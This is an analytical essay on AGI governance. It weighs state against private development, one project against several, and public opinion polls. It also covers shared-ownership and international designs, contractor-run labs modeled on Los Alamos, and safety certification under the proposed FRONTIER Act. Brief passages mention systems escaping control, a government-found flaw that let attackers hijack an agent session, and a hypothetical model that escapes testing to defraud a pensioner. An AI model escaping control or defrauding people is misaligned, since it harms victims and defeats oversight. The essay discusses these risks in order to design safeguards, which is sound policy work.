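Aschenbrenner acknowledges the state's weaknesses and is "not confident" that a government AGI project would be competent. After Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research money. In 1941 an American committee ignored for months a British report that a bomb was coming. Aschenbrenner still favors a government project because he judges that companies would do worse. His case depends heavily on the speed of the intelligence explosion. With slower progress, officials would have time to write rules, see which ones failed and tighten them.

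### The case for private development under law

The best case for leaving AGI development to companies requires little trust in them. It holds that several companies under the same laws would spread power, bring skill and speed, and have commercial reasons to serve the public. It also holds that the state would remain free to regulate them because it would not be building AGI itself.

Power is more dispersed when several companies have similar models, because each employs experts who can recognize and expose misconduct by the others. The government is a further check, since it is separate from them all. Critics can fairly reply that four or five companies are too few to disperse power much, and that one might pull far ahead once its AI systems did its research. Hadshar and Davidson are very concerned about this, and suggest that the law could give outsiders extensive oversight of the leading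 company. It could also require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. But selling weights would create more copies for spies to steal, which would worsen the security problem Aschenbrenner raises.

The companies' most obvious advantage is skill. Meta struggled to match it, and a government would too. The Manhattan Project is the standard counterexample, but it recruited during a world war, and its physicists were not turning down fortunes elsewhere to join. A government could hire a whole company under contract, which would keep the team together, at least at first.

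Speed is a more doubtful advantage. A government project would probably be more bureaucratic and therefore slower. People who mainly fear China will want the faster arrangement, but those who mainly fear losing control of AI may prefer the slower one.

The commercial argument for private development is that competition widens access to AI. A company that keeps its best model to itself loses sales to a rival with something similar, so people get better tools sooner and at lower prices. This matters more as AI becomes more powerful, because those without it will have less influence over their own lives. The argument's weakness is that customers pay for what helps them, not to protect strangers from someone else's misuse, and they may be unable to tell a safe model from one that only seems safe. Laws on liability and testing can correct some of this, so the argument supports private development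 under such laws.

Aschenbrenner could reply that his project would only postpone civilian uses until the initial danger had passed. But this kind of emergency has no natural end, and the officials running the project would help decide when it was over.

The remaining argument is about who would regulate the developer. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave the regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. However, one part of a government can regulate another. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* cites the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, as a precedent for public control of AI infrastructure. The TVA runs nuclear plants under licenses from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has fined it for violations. But the commission does not regulate most of the nuclear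 weapons program, and an AGI project motivated by fears about China would resemble that program more than a power company.

Keeping AGI development private does not guarantee an independent regulator either. Companies lobby, and officials may hesitate to punish a supplier that the military cannot replace. The problem is smaller when there are several suppliers, because the government can turn to another one.

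### Who runs development, and how many projects there are

Much of the case for private development would fail if only one company remained. The debate often treats whether the state or a company should run development and whether there should be one project or several as a single question. Aschenbrenner answers both together, since he expects the leading laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, into one national effort. The answers can be combined in four ways.

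| | One project | Several projects |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | A merged national project. For: democratic authority, state security and no domestic race. Against: the greatest concentration of power, and a state that regulates itself. | Rival state laboratories. For: democratic authority and state security, with some checking by rivals. Against: a state that regulates itself, and weak incentives to serve users. |
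| **Private** | A monopoly, after a merger or because one company pulls far ahead. For: no domestic race, and a separate regulator. Against: great power that nobody elected, and little pressure to serve users. | Roughly the present American arrangement. For: dispersed power, competition for users and a separate regulator. Against: racing, and more places from which to steal weights. |

Whether a government or a company runs development mainly affects legitimacy and the regulator's independence, while the number of projects mainly affects racing and the dispersal of power. Both choices affect security, because a state has better defenses than a company and a single project has fewer systems to defend. Both also affect users, because good service requires a profit motive and a competitor.

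Someone worried only about racing therefore has no particular reason to want the state in charge, and someone who wants democratic authority could ask for two or three public laboratories. The United States did this in 1952, when it set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, partly to give Los Alamos competition. Hadshar and Davidson also point out that a government can be deeply involved through defense contracts and partnerships without merging anything. Even Aschenbrenner thinks the project he proposes could be a joint venture between the state, the AI laboratories and the cloud companies, which would fall between the two rows of the table.

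Italy's Five Star Movement wants state-run AI so that large technology companies will not influence public institutions. The party merges the question of whether the state should run AI with the question of whether the country controls it. As Il Foglio observed, Italy could keep its data under national control and verify the systems it uses by buying from private Italian or European companies.

### What merging the projects would change

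Hadshar and Davidson give the fullest discussion of how many AGI projects there should be, in what they call a rough research note. They conclude that merging Western AGI development into one project would probably do more harm than good, but they are very unsure.

Merging Western developers into one project would remove most of the racing between them, though teams inside the project might still race one another. It would also remove the benefits of competition. Rivals examine each other's systems, and some publish safety research to look more responsible. A merger would therefore add little if regulators could restrain a race between separate companies.

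Merging Western AGI projects would pool their computing power, which might lengthen the American lead over China and leave more time later to stop and check the work. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or by blockading Taiwan to slow the Americans down. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the American effort. Even with a long lead, politicians who had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it awkward to announce a pause.

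A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them. It would also be a far more tempting target, and foreign governments might attack before its defenses were ready. If it grew larger than all the separate projects combined, it would have more staff and buildings for spies to infiltrate. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would be more likely to keep model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has great resources and would have even more reason to use them. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because his main worry is China.

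A merger would clearly concentrate power, though nobody knows by how much. The single project would have more resources than any company has now, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose abuses. The project would also be closer to the government, since a president can control one project much more tightly than five. This concentration would make it easier for a small group to seize control of the country. Another Forethought note, *AGI and World Government*, raises the more extreme possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government.

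Careful design could reduce the danger. The project might only train and test the basic models, for instance, and let many companies adapt them and sell the results. The law could forbid it to lobby, buy advertising or invest in the media. But the officials who made these rules could later drop them, whereas a company with competitors has to keep its customers or fail. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no convincing explanation of what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks on it.

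Another argument for merging, which they cover only in part, is that every separate project is another chance to build a system that escapes control. Suppose four projects each had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single project. These figures are invented, and the calculation exaggerates the difference, because developers use similar methods and would tend to succeed or fail together. A merged project might also be riskier than any of the four if no rival could examine its work. Still, the argument should worry anyone who thinks one failure could be irreversible.

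Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, so they worry more about concentrated power. They say many people's estimates are higher, and someone with a higher estimate might weigh the two risks differently. Hadshar and Davidson would reconsider if the government could not keep several projects secure, if regulation could not restrain Western racing, or if China lacked the chips to speed up in response.

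Their tentative conclusion seems right for the United States at present. Congress could get many of the benefits of a merger by other means, such as security standards and binding limits on the pace of development, while the independent centers of power that a merger would remove would be very hard to restore. But Congress has not passed such laws, and the case for several private projects gets weaker the longer it waits.

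### Is a single project inevitable?

Some people skip these arguments because they think the government will take over regardless of what anyone prefers. Aschenbrenner compares AI to Covid in early 2020, when officials dismissed the danger for weeks and Congress then quickly appropriated trillions of dollars. He expects a similarly sudden response to a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems by itself. He argues that if the takeover is coming anyway, it would be better to start early and have a couple of years to improve security and prepare key officials.

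Hadshar and Davidson accept that conditional but doubt that a merger is inevitable. They argue that rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue evenly and both still cover their costs. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly. The government will probably get involved for national security reasons, but it could do so in many ways. It could start by sending officials to each laboratory to ask to follow its progress, and a company that knew how much legal trouble the government could cause would probably let them in.

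As of late 2026, only part of Aschenbrenner's forecast has come true. Dangerous incidents have alarmed officials, but the leading laboratories have not merged and Trump has rejected nationalization. The government's response so far looks more like improvised regulation than a Manhattan Project, though Aschenbrenner's timetable runs to 2028 and he may still be right.

### Whom the public trusts

Surveys suggest that Americans want the government to be able to overrule AI companies, but are much less clear about who should run the technology. On June 18 and 19, 2026, Verasight asked 1,690 US adults for their general view of safety disputes between the government and AI companies. Forty-nine percent chose "The government should generally have the final say, even if AI companies disagree". Fifteen percent chose the companies, on the ground that they understand the technology better, and 35 percent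 were unsure.

In the same survey, 81 percent supported letting the federal government block the release of a system "if it is found to pose a risk". That figure probably overstates firm support, because the results show no "not sure" option and the question covers only systems already found to pose a risk. When Verasight asked who respondents trusted more to determine whether a particular Anthropic model was safe, 30 percent chose the government, 14 percent chose Anthropic and 56 percent said they did not know enough to answer.

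Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, came closer to asking who should run AGI. In March and April 2025, they asked 2,000 US adults on a RAND Corporation panel who they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary and none of the above.

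"None of the above" was the most common single answer. Among respondents who chose another option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, while the US government and private firms each got moderate support. Respondents who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. The researchers treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could equally express distrust of every option. They also describe the answers as preferences about oversight, although the question was about management and operation. A person might want a partnership to run the systems and Congress to oversee it.

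The wording of a poll can change whether the public appears to favor companies or government. In a Fox News poll of December 2025 on who should oversee AI, the technology industry came first with 28 percent of voters, ahead of state governments (26 percent), Congress (24 percent) and the president (11 percent). Yet the three government options together had 61 percent. In February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for ITIF, a technology think tank. The main finding is the title of ITIF's report, *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). This does not necessarily contradict Verasight's finding, since people may want both companies and the government to be able to stop uses of AI that they consider dangerous.

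Public trust in both AI companies and the government is low. Anthropic's survey, published in June 2026, found that 15 percent of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. But Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gave the federal government a lower net score for using AI responsibly (−28) than AI companies (−14). The public seems to trust the government more to oversee AI than to use it, and a government project would require it to do both.

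Public ownership is more popular than those scores might suggest. Verasight asked respondents about Senator Sanders's plan to move half of AI companies' stock into a public fund, and named him as the sponsor to about half of them. Sixty-four percent of that group supported the plan, compared with 69 percent of those told only that "a Senator" had proposed it. But the description did not mention board seats or votes, so supporters of the plan may not have wanted officials to run a laboratory.

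Attitudes toward the government also depend on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. In the October poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while 67 percent disapproved of the president's handling of AI. Many people who trusted a government AGI project at the start might not trust it after an election, because it would pass from one president to the next.

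## Joint ventures, contractor-run laboratories and other mixed arrangements

People in the RAND survey who wanted a partnership to run advanced AI could have had different arrangements in mind. A partnership might be a company with foreign governments among its shareholders, or a government laboratory that pays a company to do the work. These two arrangements would put different people in charge of almost every important decision.

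*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that companies build AGI and that people around the world own those companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) describes a treaty organization in which member states vote. The oldest of these designs is the American nuclear weapons laboratory, which the government owns and a contractor operates.

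The table shows who would make each of the eight decisions. The last column covers a hypothetical AGI laboratory operating on the same terms as a weapons laboratory.

| Decision | Open global investment | Allied partnership | International project | Contractor-run laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Company, unless the host government forbids it | US government, after consulting allies and companies | Member states by simple majority, so in effect the US | Federal agency, on the contractor's proposal |
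| Safety standard | Host government | US government, after consultation | Two-thirds of votes | Federal agency |
| Testing | Left to the host government's rules | The partnership, perhaps under an international agency | Left open | Contractor, with federal review |
| Internal use | Company, within the law | US government | Unclear | Federal agency |
| Release | Company, with a government veto | US government | Two-thirds of votes and of founding members | Federal agency |
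| Users | Company, within export controls and local law | The partnership, or licensed bodies in each country | Member states, with restricted access for others | Federal agency |
| Shutdown | Company or host government | US government | Founding members, through kill switches | Federal agency or contractor |
| Cost of harm | Company, under ordinary law | Left open | Left open | Mostly the government, if it indemnifies the contractor |

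Belfield and Forethought leave a serious gap in the last row. International organizations usually have immunity from lawsuits in national courts, so people harmed by a jointly owned model might have nobody to sue.

### Open global investment

Bostrom's model has five elements:

1. People and institutions in many countries can buy shares in the company or companies that develop AGI.
2. Laws, pledges and corporate structures make it hard for any government to seize them.
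3. The companies have stronger internal governance than ordinary large firms, such as more frequent board meetings.
4. They work under a government's rules for responsible AI, and perhaps in a formal partnership with it.
5. States add international agreements as far as these are desirable and feasible.

Bostrom's main example is an imaginary American firm called AGI Corp. Pension funds, private investors and foreign states, including rival powers, can buy its shares, with any one country perhaps limited to 20 percent. The US government can block an unsafe product or halt work on more advanced models, but it promises not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several. If there were only one, the government might subsidize it and keep advanced chips from its competitors,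 which would bring back the dangers of a monopoly.

Bostrom claims that a shareholder-owned AGI company under government oversight would have several advantages over a nationalized project. The company and the government would both have to agree to a risky launch, whereas officials running a state project could go ahead alone. Property law is old and well tested, and influential shareholders would have a personal reason to defend it. Foreign governments that owned part of the company would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Private investors would also supply much of the money.

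Bostrom also argues that wide shareholding is fairer than a purely American state project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). If all Americans, who are about 4.2 percent of the world's population, had equal shares in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates the figure for worldwide stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is still extremely unequal but a little less so. With wide shareholding, people too poor to invest would have almost no say unless a government or charity bought shares for them.

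The comparison works better for money than for power. AGI Corp has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and founders might get the 1,000-vote shares. If they held 1 percent of all shares in that form and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have about 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would like votes to be spread widely. But founders would have to agree to the plan, and letting them keep control is one of the most likely ways to persuade them.

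Some critics object that founders and early investors would get too much however many people bought in later, because new shareholders would pay a high price while the early ones kept an enormous gain. The objection is partly about fairness and partly about incentives, since the critics think that some of these people made the world less safe by speeding up AI and should not profit from it. A defender of the model can answer that the founders and early investors invested under the rules of the time, and that governments could still tax very large gains more heavily.

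That answer is limited because the model depends on the government's promise not to impose punitive taxes. A higher tax rate on every trillion-dollar fortune would probably be compatible with that promise, but Senator Sanders's levy of half the companies' equity would not. Founders' extra votes could also expire after some years, as they do at some listed companies. This would reduce founders' control of the company without taking their fortunes.

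The protections against seizure would also weaken the government's power to shut down a dangerous model. Bostrom suggests moving some data centers and model weights abroad, so that the US government could not seize everything. He also describes American data centers that would run only while enough foreign governments kept sending them coded approval. These measures might reassure investors, but to shut down a model, officials would have to reach copies that the company had deliberately placed beyond their control.

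Bostrom accepts that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI advanced very fast. In that case, he would have company leaders meet regularly with a government task force, or put officials inside the company. This is sensible, but the shareholders' independence would be worth less the closer officials came to daily decisions.

### A partnership led by the United States

If spending keeps rising, Belfield expects the largest computing clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than all but a few companies and states could afford. He therefore proposes that the United States share the cost with democratic allies and the companies. Each would also contribute something the others need. For example, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea are essential to making advanced chips, and the American companies know how to train frontier models.

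His model is the program that developed the F-35 fighter. Lockheed Martin was the lead contractor, and allies joined at one of three levels, which reflected how much they paid. Their level affected what technology they received and how soon. An AI partnership would begin with a pilot, in which the partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a cluster in the United States under American security, and train one frontier model there. If the pilot worked, they would pay for a new, larger cluster every year or two.

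Chipmakers might eventually sell their newest chips only to the partnership for a time. Belfield stresses that this would not ban private companies from training frontier models. But those companies would have to use older chips, so the effect would be close to a ban.

Allies would have influence but no formal votes. Belfield thinks a voting system would risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so he expects the US government to decide after consulting its allies, who could object or leave.

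Belfield ranks the partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven properties. He puts it first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding races and preventing misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and the one for legitimacy is doubtful. He thinks the partnership would be more legitimate because several democratic governments would form it, but only one of them would make the decisions.

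An ally's threat to leave would also weaken with time. Early on, an ally could slow the whole project by withholding chipmaking equipment, but its departure might matter much less once enough chips were running in American data centers. Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists, and the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. Belfield contrasts this history with the open debate he expects in a partnership, but a right to be consulted would not stop the United States from shutting out its partners again.

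### An international project and the example of Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes giving allies real votes, in a design modeled on Intelsat, which successfully built the first global communications satellite network. The United States had the technology to build the network alone, but it wanted goodwill in developing countries and did not want the telephone company AT&T to own the system. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company owned half by telecommunications carriers and half by the public. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own the network, with COMSAT as its manager. COMSAT hired other companies to develop the technology.

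Each country's share of the vote depended on how much it was expected to use the network. The United States had 60.1 percent at first and could never fall below 50.5 percent under the initial agreement. Important decisions needed another 12.5 percentage points on top of the American share, which required at least some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days of disagreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 points, so European countries could delay such a decision but not block it. Members took most decisions unanimously. The network covered the world by 1969, and a permanent agreement in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent.

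The AGI project in Forethought's plan would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip industry. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other founders 15 percent between them. Ten percent would go to countries that followed the project's rules. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies would get no votes.

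The project would contract with one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise. Members would prohibit very large training runs elsewhere unless the project approved them. The United States could settle ordinary questions alone, but major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would have to persuade five of the other eight founders.

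Forethought's draft treaty leaves out the requirement for the founders' separate consent. Without it, the United States would need fewer than 15 extra points, which it could get from countries that bought in later, without the support of any founding ally. It might not need any other country's support, because if companies bought the whole 23 percent and only voting shares counted, it would have 52 of 77 points, or 67.5 percent. The allies' influence over major decisions therefore depends heavily on whether a final treaty restores the separate consent requirement.

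Technical safeguards would support the voting rules. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centers. If feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds agreed. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it had built AGI. But if each founder could use a kill switch alone, a rival state could halt everything by pressuring one government. If several had to agree, they might act too late in an emergency. Splitting the weights also protects stored copies better than copies being used to run the model.

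Intelsat had an easier task than a similar venture for AGI would. Armed forces built separate satellite systems for secret communications, but they will probably want the strongest AGI for themselves. The US government also controlled the rockets that Intelsat needed, while private companies hold today's frontier models and most of the chips. However, Forethought notes that the United States depends more on allies for AI than it did for satellites, so those allies have more bargaining power.

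The most worrying difference is timing. Intelsat's other members accepted American control at first because they could expect a better deal later. The AGI treaty would promise permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But a country that had gained a decisive lead from AGI would have little reason to give up power then. Forethought tentatively favors an international project, but worries that it could be bureaucratic, make poor decisions and concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would.

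### Los Alamos: who decides at a contractor-run laboratory

A government that hires a company to build AGI would have to decide how much to leave to the company. The United States has faced the same problem since 1943 at Los Alamos, the government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory in New Mexico where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs.

The Energy Department owns the site and oversees it through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Since 2018 the staff have worked for Triad National Security, a company formed by the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and Battelle, a nonprofit research organization. They are not civil servants, so the laboratory has more freedom over hiring and pay than a federal agency. That freedom would ease the recruitment problem in Schneier and Sanders's plan for public AI laboratories. When a new contractor takes over,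 most of the staff keep their jobs and change employers.

The NNSA sets the laboratory's main tasks and funds them with money from Congress. It gives the contractor a performance plan each year, grades the results and adjusts the fee accordingly. The laboratory can choose a small part of its research.

The contractor and the government both take part in safety decisions. The contractor writes a safety analysis for each major nuclear facility, and federal officials must approve it. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, also inspects the site and makes recommendations to the energy secretary, but it cannot impose fines. The contractor's managers can also stop work. In 2013 the laboratory's director paused operations at its plutonium facility because of weaknesses in the precautions against accidental chain reactions, and some of the work did not resume for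 years.

In February 2014 these safeguards failed. A drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository near Carlsbad, New Mexico, and released radioactive material, exposing about 20 workers to small doses. The drum contained nitrate salts packed with a wheat-based cat litter that could react with them. A mineral litter would have been much safer, but the laboratory's procedure called for an organic material. Federal investigators blamed the contractor and criticized the NNSA's local office for poor supervision.

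The contractor at the time was Los Alamos National Security, whose partners included the University of California and the engineering company Bechtel. The NNSA cut the contractor's fee for the year by about 90 percent, to a little over $6 million, and took away a contract extension. After further safety problems, the NNSA put the contract out to competition, and Triad won it. The repository was closed for nearly three years. The Energy Department settled New Mexico's claims by agreeing to about $74 million of projects in the state.

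This was accountability by Bovens's test, since the contractor had to answer to a body that could punish it and did so. But the withheld fee was small compared with the cost of the accident, and the University of California returned as a partner in the new contractor. The NNSA's local office had no fee to lose, although its supervision had also failed.

A contractor-run AGI laboratory would let the government own the weights and make the important decisions without employing the researchers. The main objection is that officials would depend on the contractor to understand what they owned. The behavior of a new AI system is much harder to explain to an inspector than the wrong cat litter in the Los Alamos drum.

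Obtaining a model to start with would also be hard. The government would have to train one from scratch, buy or license one from a frontier developer, or seize one and pay compensation. Los Alamos works mainly for the federal government, so its arrangement offers little guidance on serving millions of private users. The government also indemnifies its nuclear contractors against most public claims after a nuclear accident. Companies might demand similar protection before running an AGI laboratory, and that protection would give them less reason to be careful.

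### Decisions that contractors may not make

American law limits what the government can hand over to a contractor. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. Under 2011 guidance from the White House budget office, which sets two main tests, a function qualifies if it exercises the sovereign power of the United States, as criminal prosecution does, or if it involves discretion that would commit the government to a course of action when existing policy leaves the choice open. Contractors may still collect information, recommend options and carry out decisions, as long as officials keep a genuine ability to decide.

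The rule limits the government's power to delegate its own work, so it would hardly affect the companies in Bostrom's model. It would matter much more in a federal laboratory or in Belfield's partnership.

A private company that decides whether to train its own model is not performing a government function. But if Congress required a federal license for each large training run, a federal official would have to approve the license, because the guidance treats approving federal licenses as inherently governmental. At a laboratory like Los Alamos, the contractor could design the run and argue that it was safe, but an official should decide whether to begin. The contractor could probably choose smaller experiments within an approved program, since officials would already have set its limits.

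A release threshold might specify how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon before the government forbade its release. An official should set this threshold, because doing so means deciding how much risk the public should bear. A contractor could test whether a model stayed below it, much as private verifiers may do under California's scheme, which the federal rule does not govern. The two roles are harder to separate when results are ambiguous, because a tester who decides that a borderline result counts as a pass is using some of the same discretion as the official who set the threshold.

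Each year the directors of the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia weapons laboratories, who are contractor employees, give their own assessments of the nuclear stockpile, including whether a nuclear test is needed. The energy and defense secretaries can add comments but must send the assessments to the president unchanged. Congress could require the same from the technical head of an AGI laboratory, so that officials eager to release a model could not edit out a warning.

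Choosing military targets is the clearest of the three cases, because the guidance lists combat and the command of military forces as inherently governmental. A contractor may supply software or analyze intelligence, but it may not decide whom to attack. AI makes even this rule harder to apply. If a contractor's model ranks hundreds of possible targets and an officer approves the list within minutes, the officer has made the formal decision but may have had no time to question how the model ranked them. The 2011 guidance calls for meaningful supervision by officials, but it gives outsiders no right to sue when an agency delegates too much, so enforcement depends mainly on the agencies and Congress.

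## Who sets the safety standard, who tests and who certifies

Responsibility for safety covers three tasks. The first is setting a standard, such as an official's threshold for releasing a model. The second is checking a particular model or company against that standard, which a contractor might do. The third is certifying the result, which means making a formal finding that a customer, an insurer or a court can rely on.

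Established industries divide these tasks in different ways. For a new medicine, the Food and Drug Administration decides what evidence it needs, the manufacturer runs the trials, and the agency approves or refuses the drug. In American financial reporting, a private board writes the accounting rules, and a private firm audits each company's accounts and signs an opinion for investors. Doing one task well does not make up for doing another badly. An honest tester who applies a lax standard can pass a dangerous model, and a strict standard achieves little if the tester sees only what the company chooses to show.

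### Self-assessment and government testing

Under a company's own safety framework, the developer sets the standard, tests the model and certifies it. This has some advantages, because the people who trained a model know it best and can act on weak evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A regulator that had to defend such a step in court might have waited for proof.

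But a company can also loosen its standard. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, and state laws now make large developers publish their frameworks. Publication lets outsiders see when a company lowers its standard but doesn't prevent the company from doing so.

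CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute only test AI systems. Neither can impose a standard on an American developer, and neither issues a certificate required for release. Their tests are still useful. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could take over the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It also gave the UK institute access to safeguards that were not public, and the institute sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

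OpenAI had invited both bodies, and most of what is public about their findings comes from OpenAI. A developer that expected a bad result could have declined or limited the tests. Government testers have access to classified knowledge about weapons that no company can match, but there are few of them. The draft bill that preceded this year's main federal proposal would have given CAISI a statutory basis and $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A single frontier developer can spend more than $300 million on computing in a few weeks.

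### Regulatory markets and Ball's exchange

If the government cannot hire enough experts, it could license private organizations to do the checking. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed this idea in their work on regulatory markets. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses several private regulators whose methods seem likely to achieve them. Every developer must hire one of these regulators, but it may choose which and may switch. The regulators compete on price and method, and the government withdraws the license of any regulator whose clients miss the targets.

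The scheme needs far fewer public experts, because officials only have to judge results. This works well for frequent harms, but much less well for catastrophes. Suppose good oversight keeps the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 percent and lax oversight lets it rise to 3 percent. Over five years, the good regulator has a 95 percent chance of a clean record and the lax one an 86 percent chance. Officials would probably see two clean records and couldn't tell which regulator was better. They would then have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires public experts.

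Dean Ball turned the idea into a voluntary exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). His proposal works as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies that are technically competent and independent of the industry.
2. Each body publishes standards for safety and security.
3. A developer that wants certification picks a body, which audits it once a year.
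4. While certified, the developer is protected from tort suits (civil claims for injury or damage) over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws its certificate.
6. The commission reviews the private bodies regularly and can revoke their licenses.

If a criminal used a certified model to defraud a pensioner, she could sue the criminal, but she could sue the developer only if its conduct fell into one of the exceptions. If the model instead escaped from the developer's test environment and defrauded her, she could sue the developer, because the protection does not cover a developer's own use of its models.

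Ball defends the protection by comparing AI to other technologies on which everything else depends. For example, victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company. He also argues that almost any misuse of human-level intelligence is foreseeable, so ordinary liability would have no natural limit. The telephone comparison is only partly convincing, because a telephone company does not listen to calls, whereas an AI developer can monitor use and train a model to refuse harmful requests. Ball lists such monitoring among the safeguards that good governance should encourage.

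The exchange also protects developers less than it once seemed to. The best-known cases of 2026, such as Anthropic's visa applications and the cyberattacks behind California's suit against OpenAI, involved the companies' own agents. Ball's protection would not have applied to these cases, so a developer that feared this kind of lawsuit would gain little by joining.

To discourage lax certification, Ball proposes that when the commission revokes a private body's license, every developer that the body certified loses its protection at once. A careful company then has a reason to avoid a body that also certifies careless ones. But with only a few frontier developers, one revocation might expose half the industry to lawsuits, so the commission might hesitate to do it. Ball suggests milder versions, in which the protection stops at, say, $500 million of property damage, or in which certification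 only creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care. Revocation would then have smaller consequences, so the commission might be more willing to use it.

### The federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, would require private verification for the biggest companies. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, supports the bill as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers.

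The bill sorts companies into three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning.
- A large frontier developer also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

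The money tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, could raise any of these thresholds but not lower them, which could become a problem as training gets more efficient. Ball put yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency at about 400 percent in 2025. Even a fourfold gain each year would cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 16 in two years, so a new developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations without being covered by the law. Its model would be well behind the frontier, but it could still do whatever had worried officials two years earlier.

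The bill requires every large developer to hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it has followed its own framework. Very large developers must also retain an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. A company that follows a weak framework faithfully could pass the audit but fail the verification.

To get a license, an IVO must submit a plan describing its tests, its methods for keeping up with new technology, its procedure for correcting faults and the qualifications of its staff. Before granting the license, the under secretary must find that the plan is adequate and that the organization is independent of the AI industry. The under secretary must revoke the license if the IVO seriously departs from its plan, loses its independence or uses obsolete methods. The IVO also loses its license if models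 it has verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the fault and the developer ignored its advice.

A developer must give the IVO unredacted records and let it examine systems and question staff, as far as the assessment reasonably requires. This access includes models the company uses only internally. The developer may impose narrow security rules to protect trade secrets, but the IVO must describe any important limit on its access in its report.

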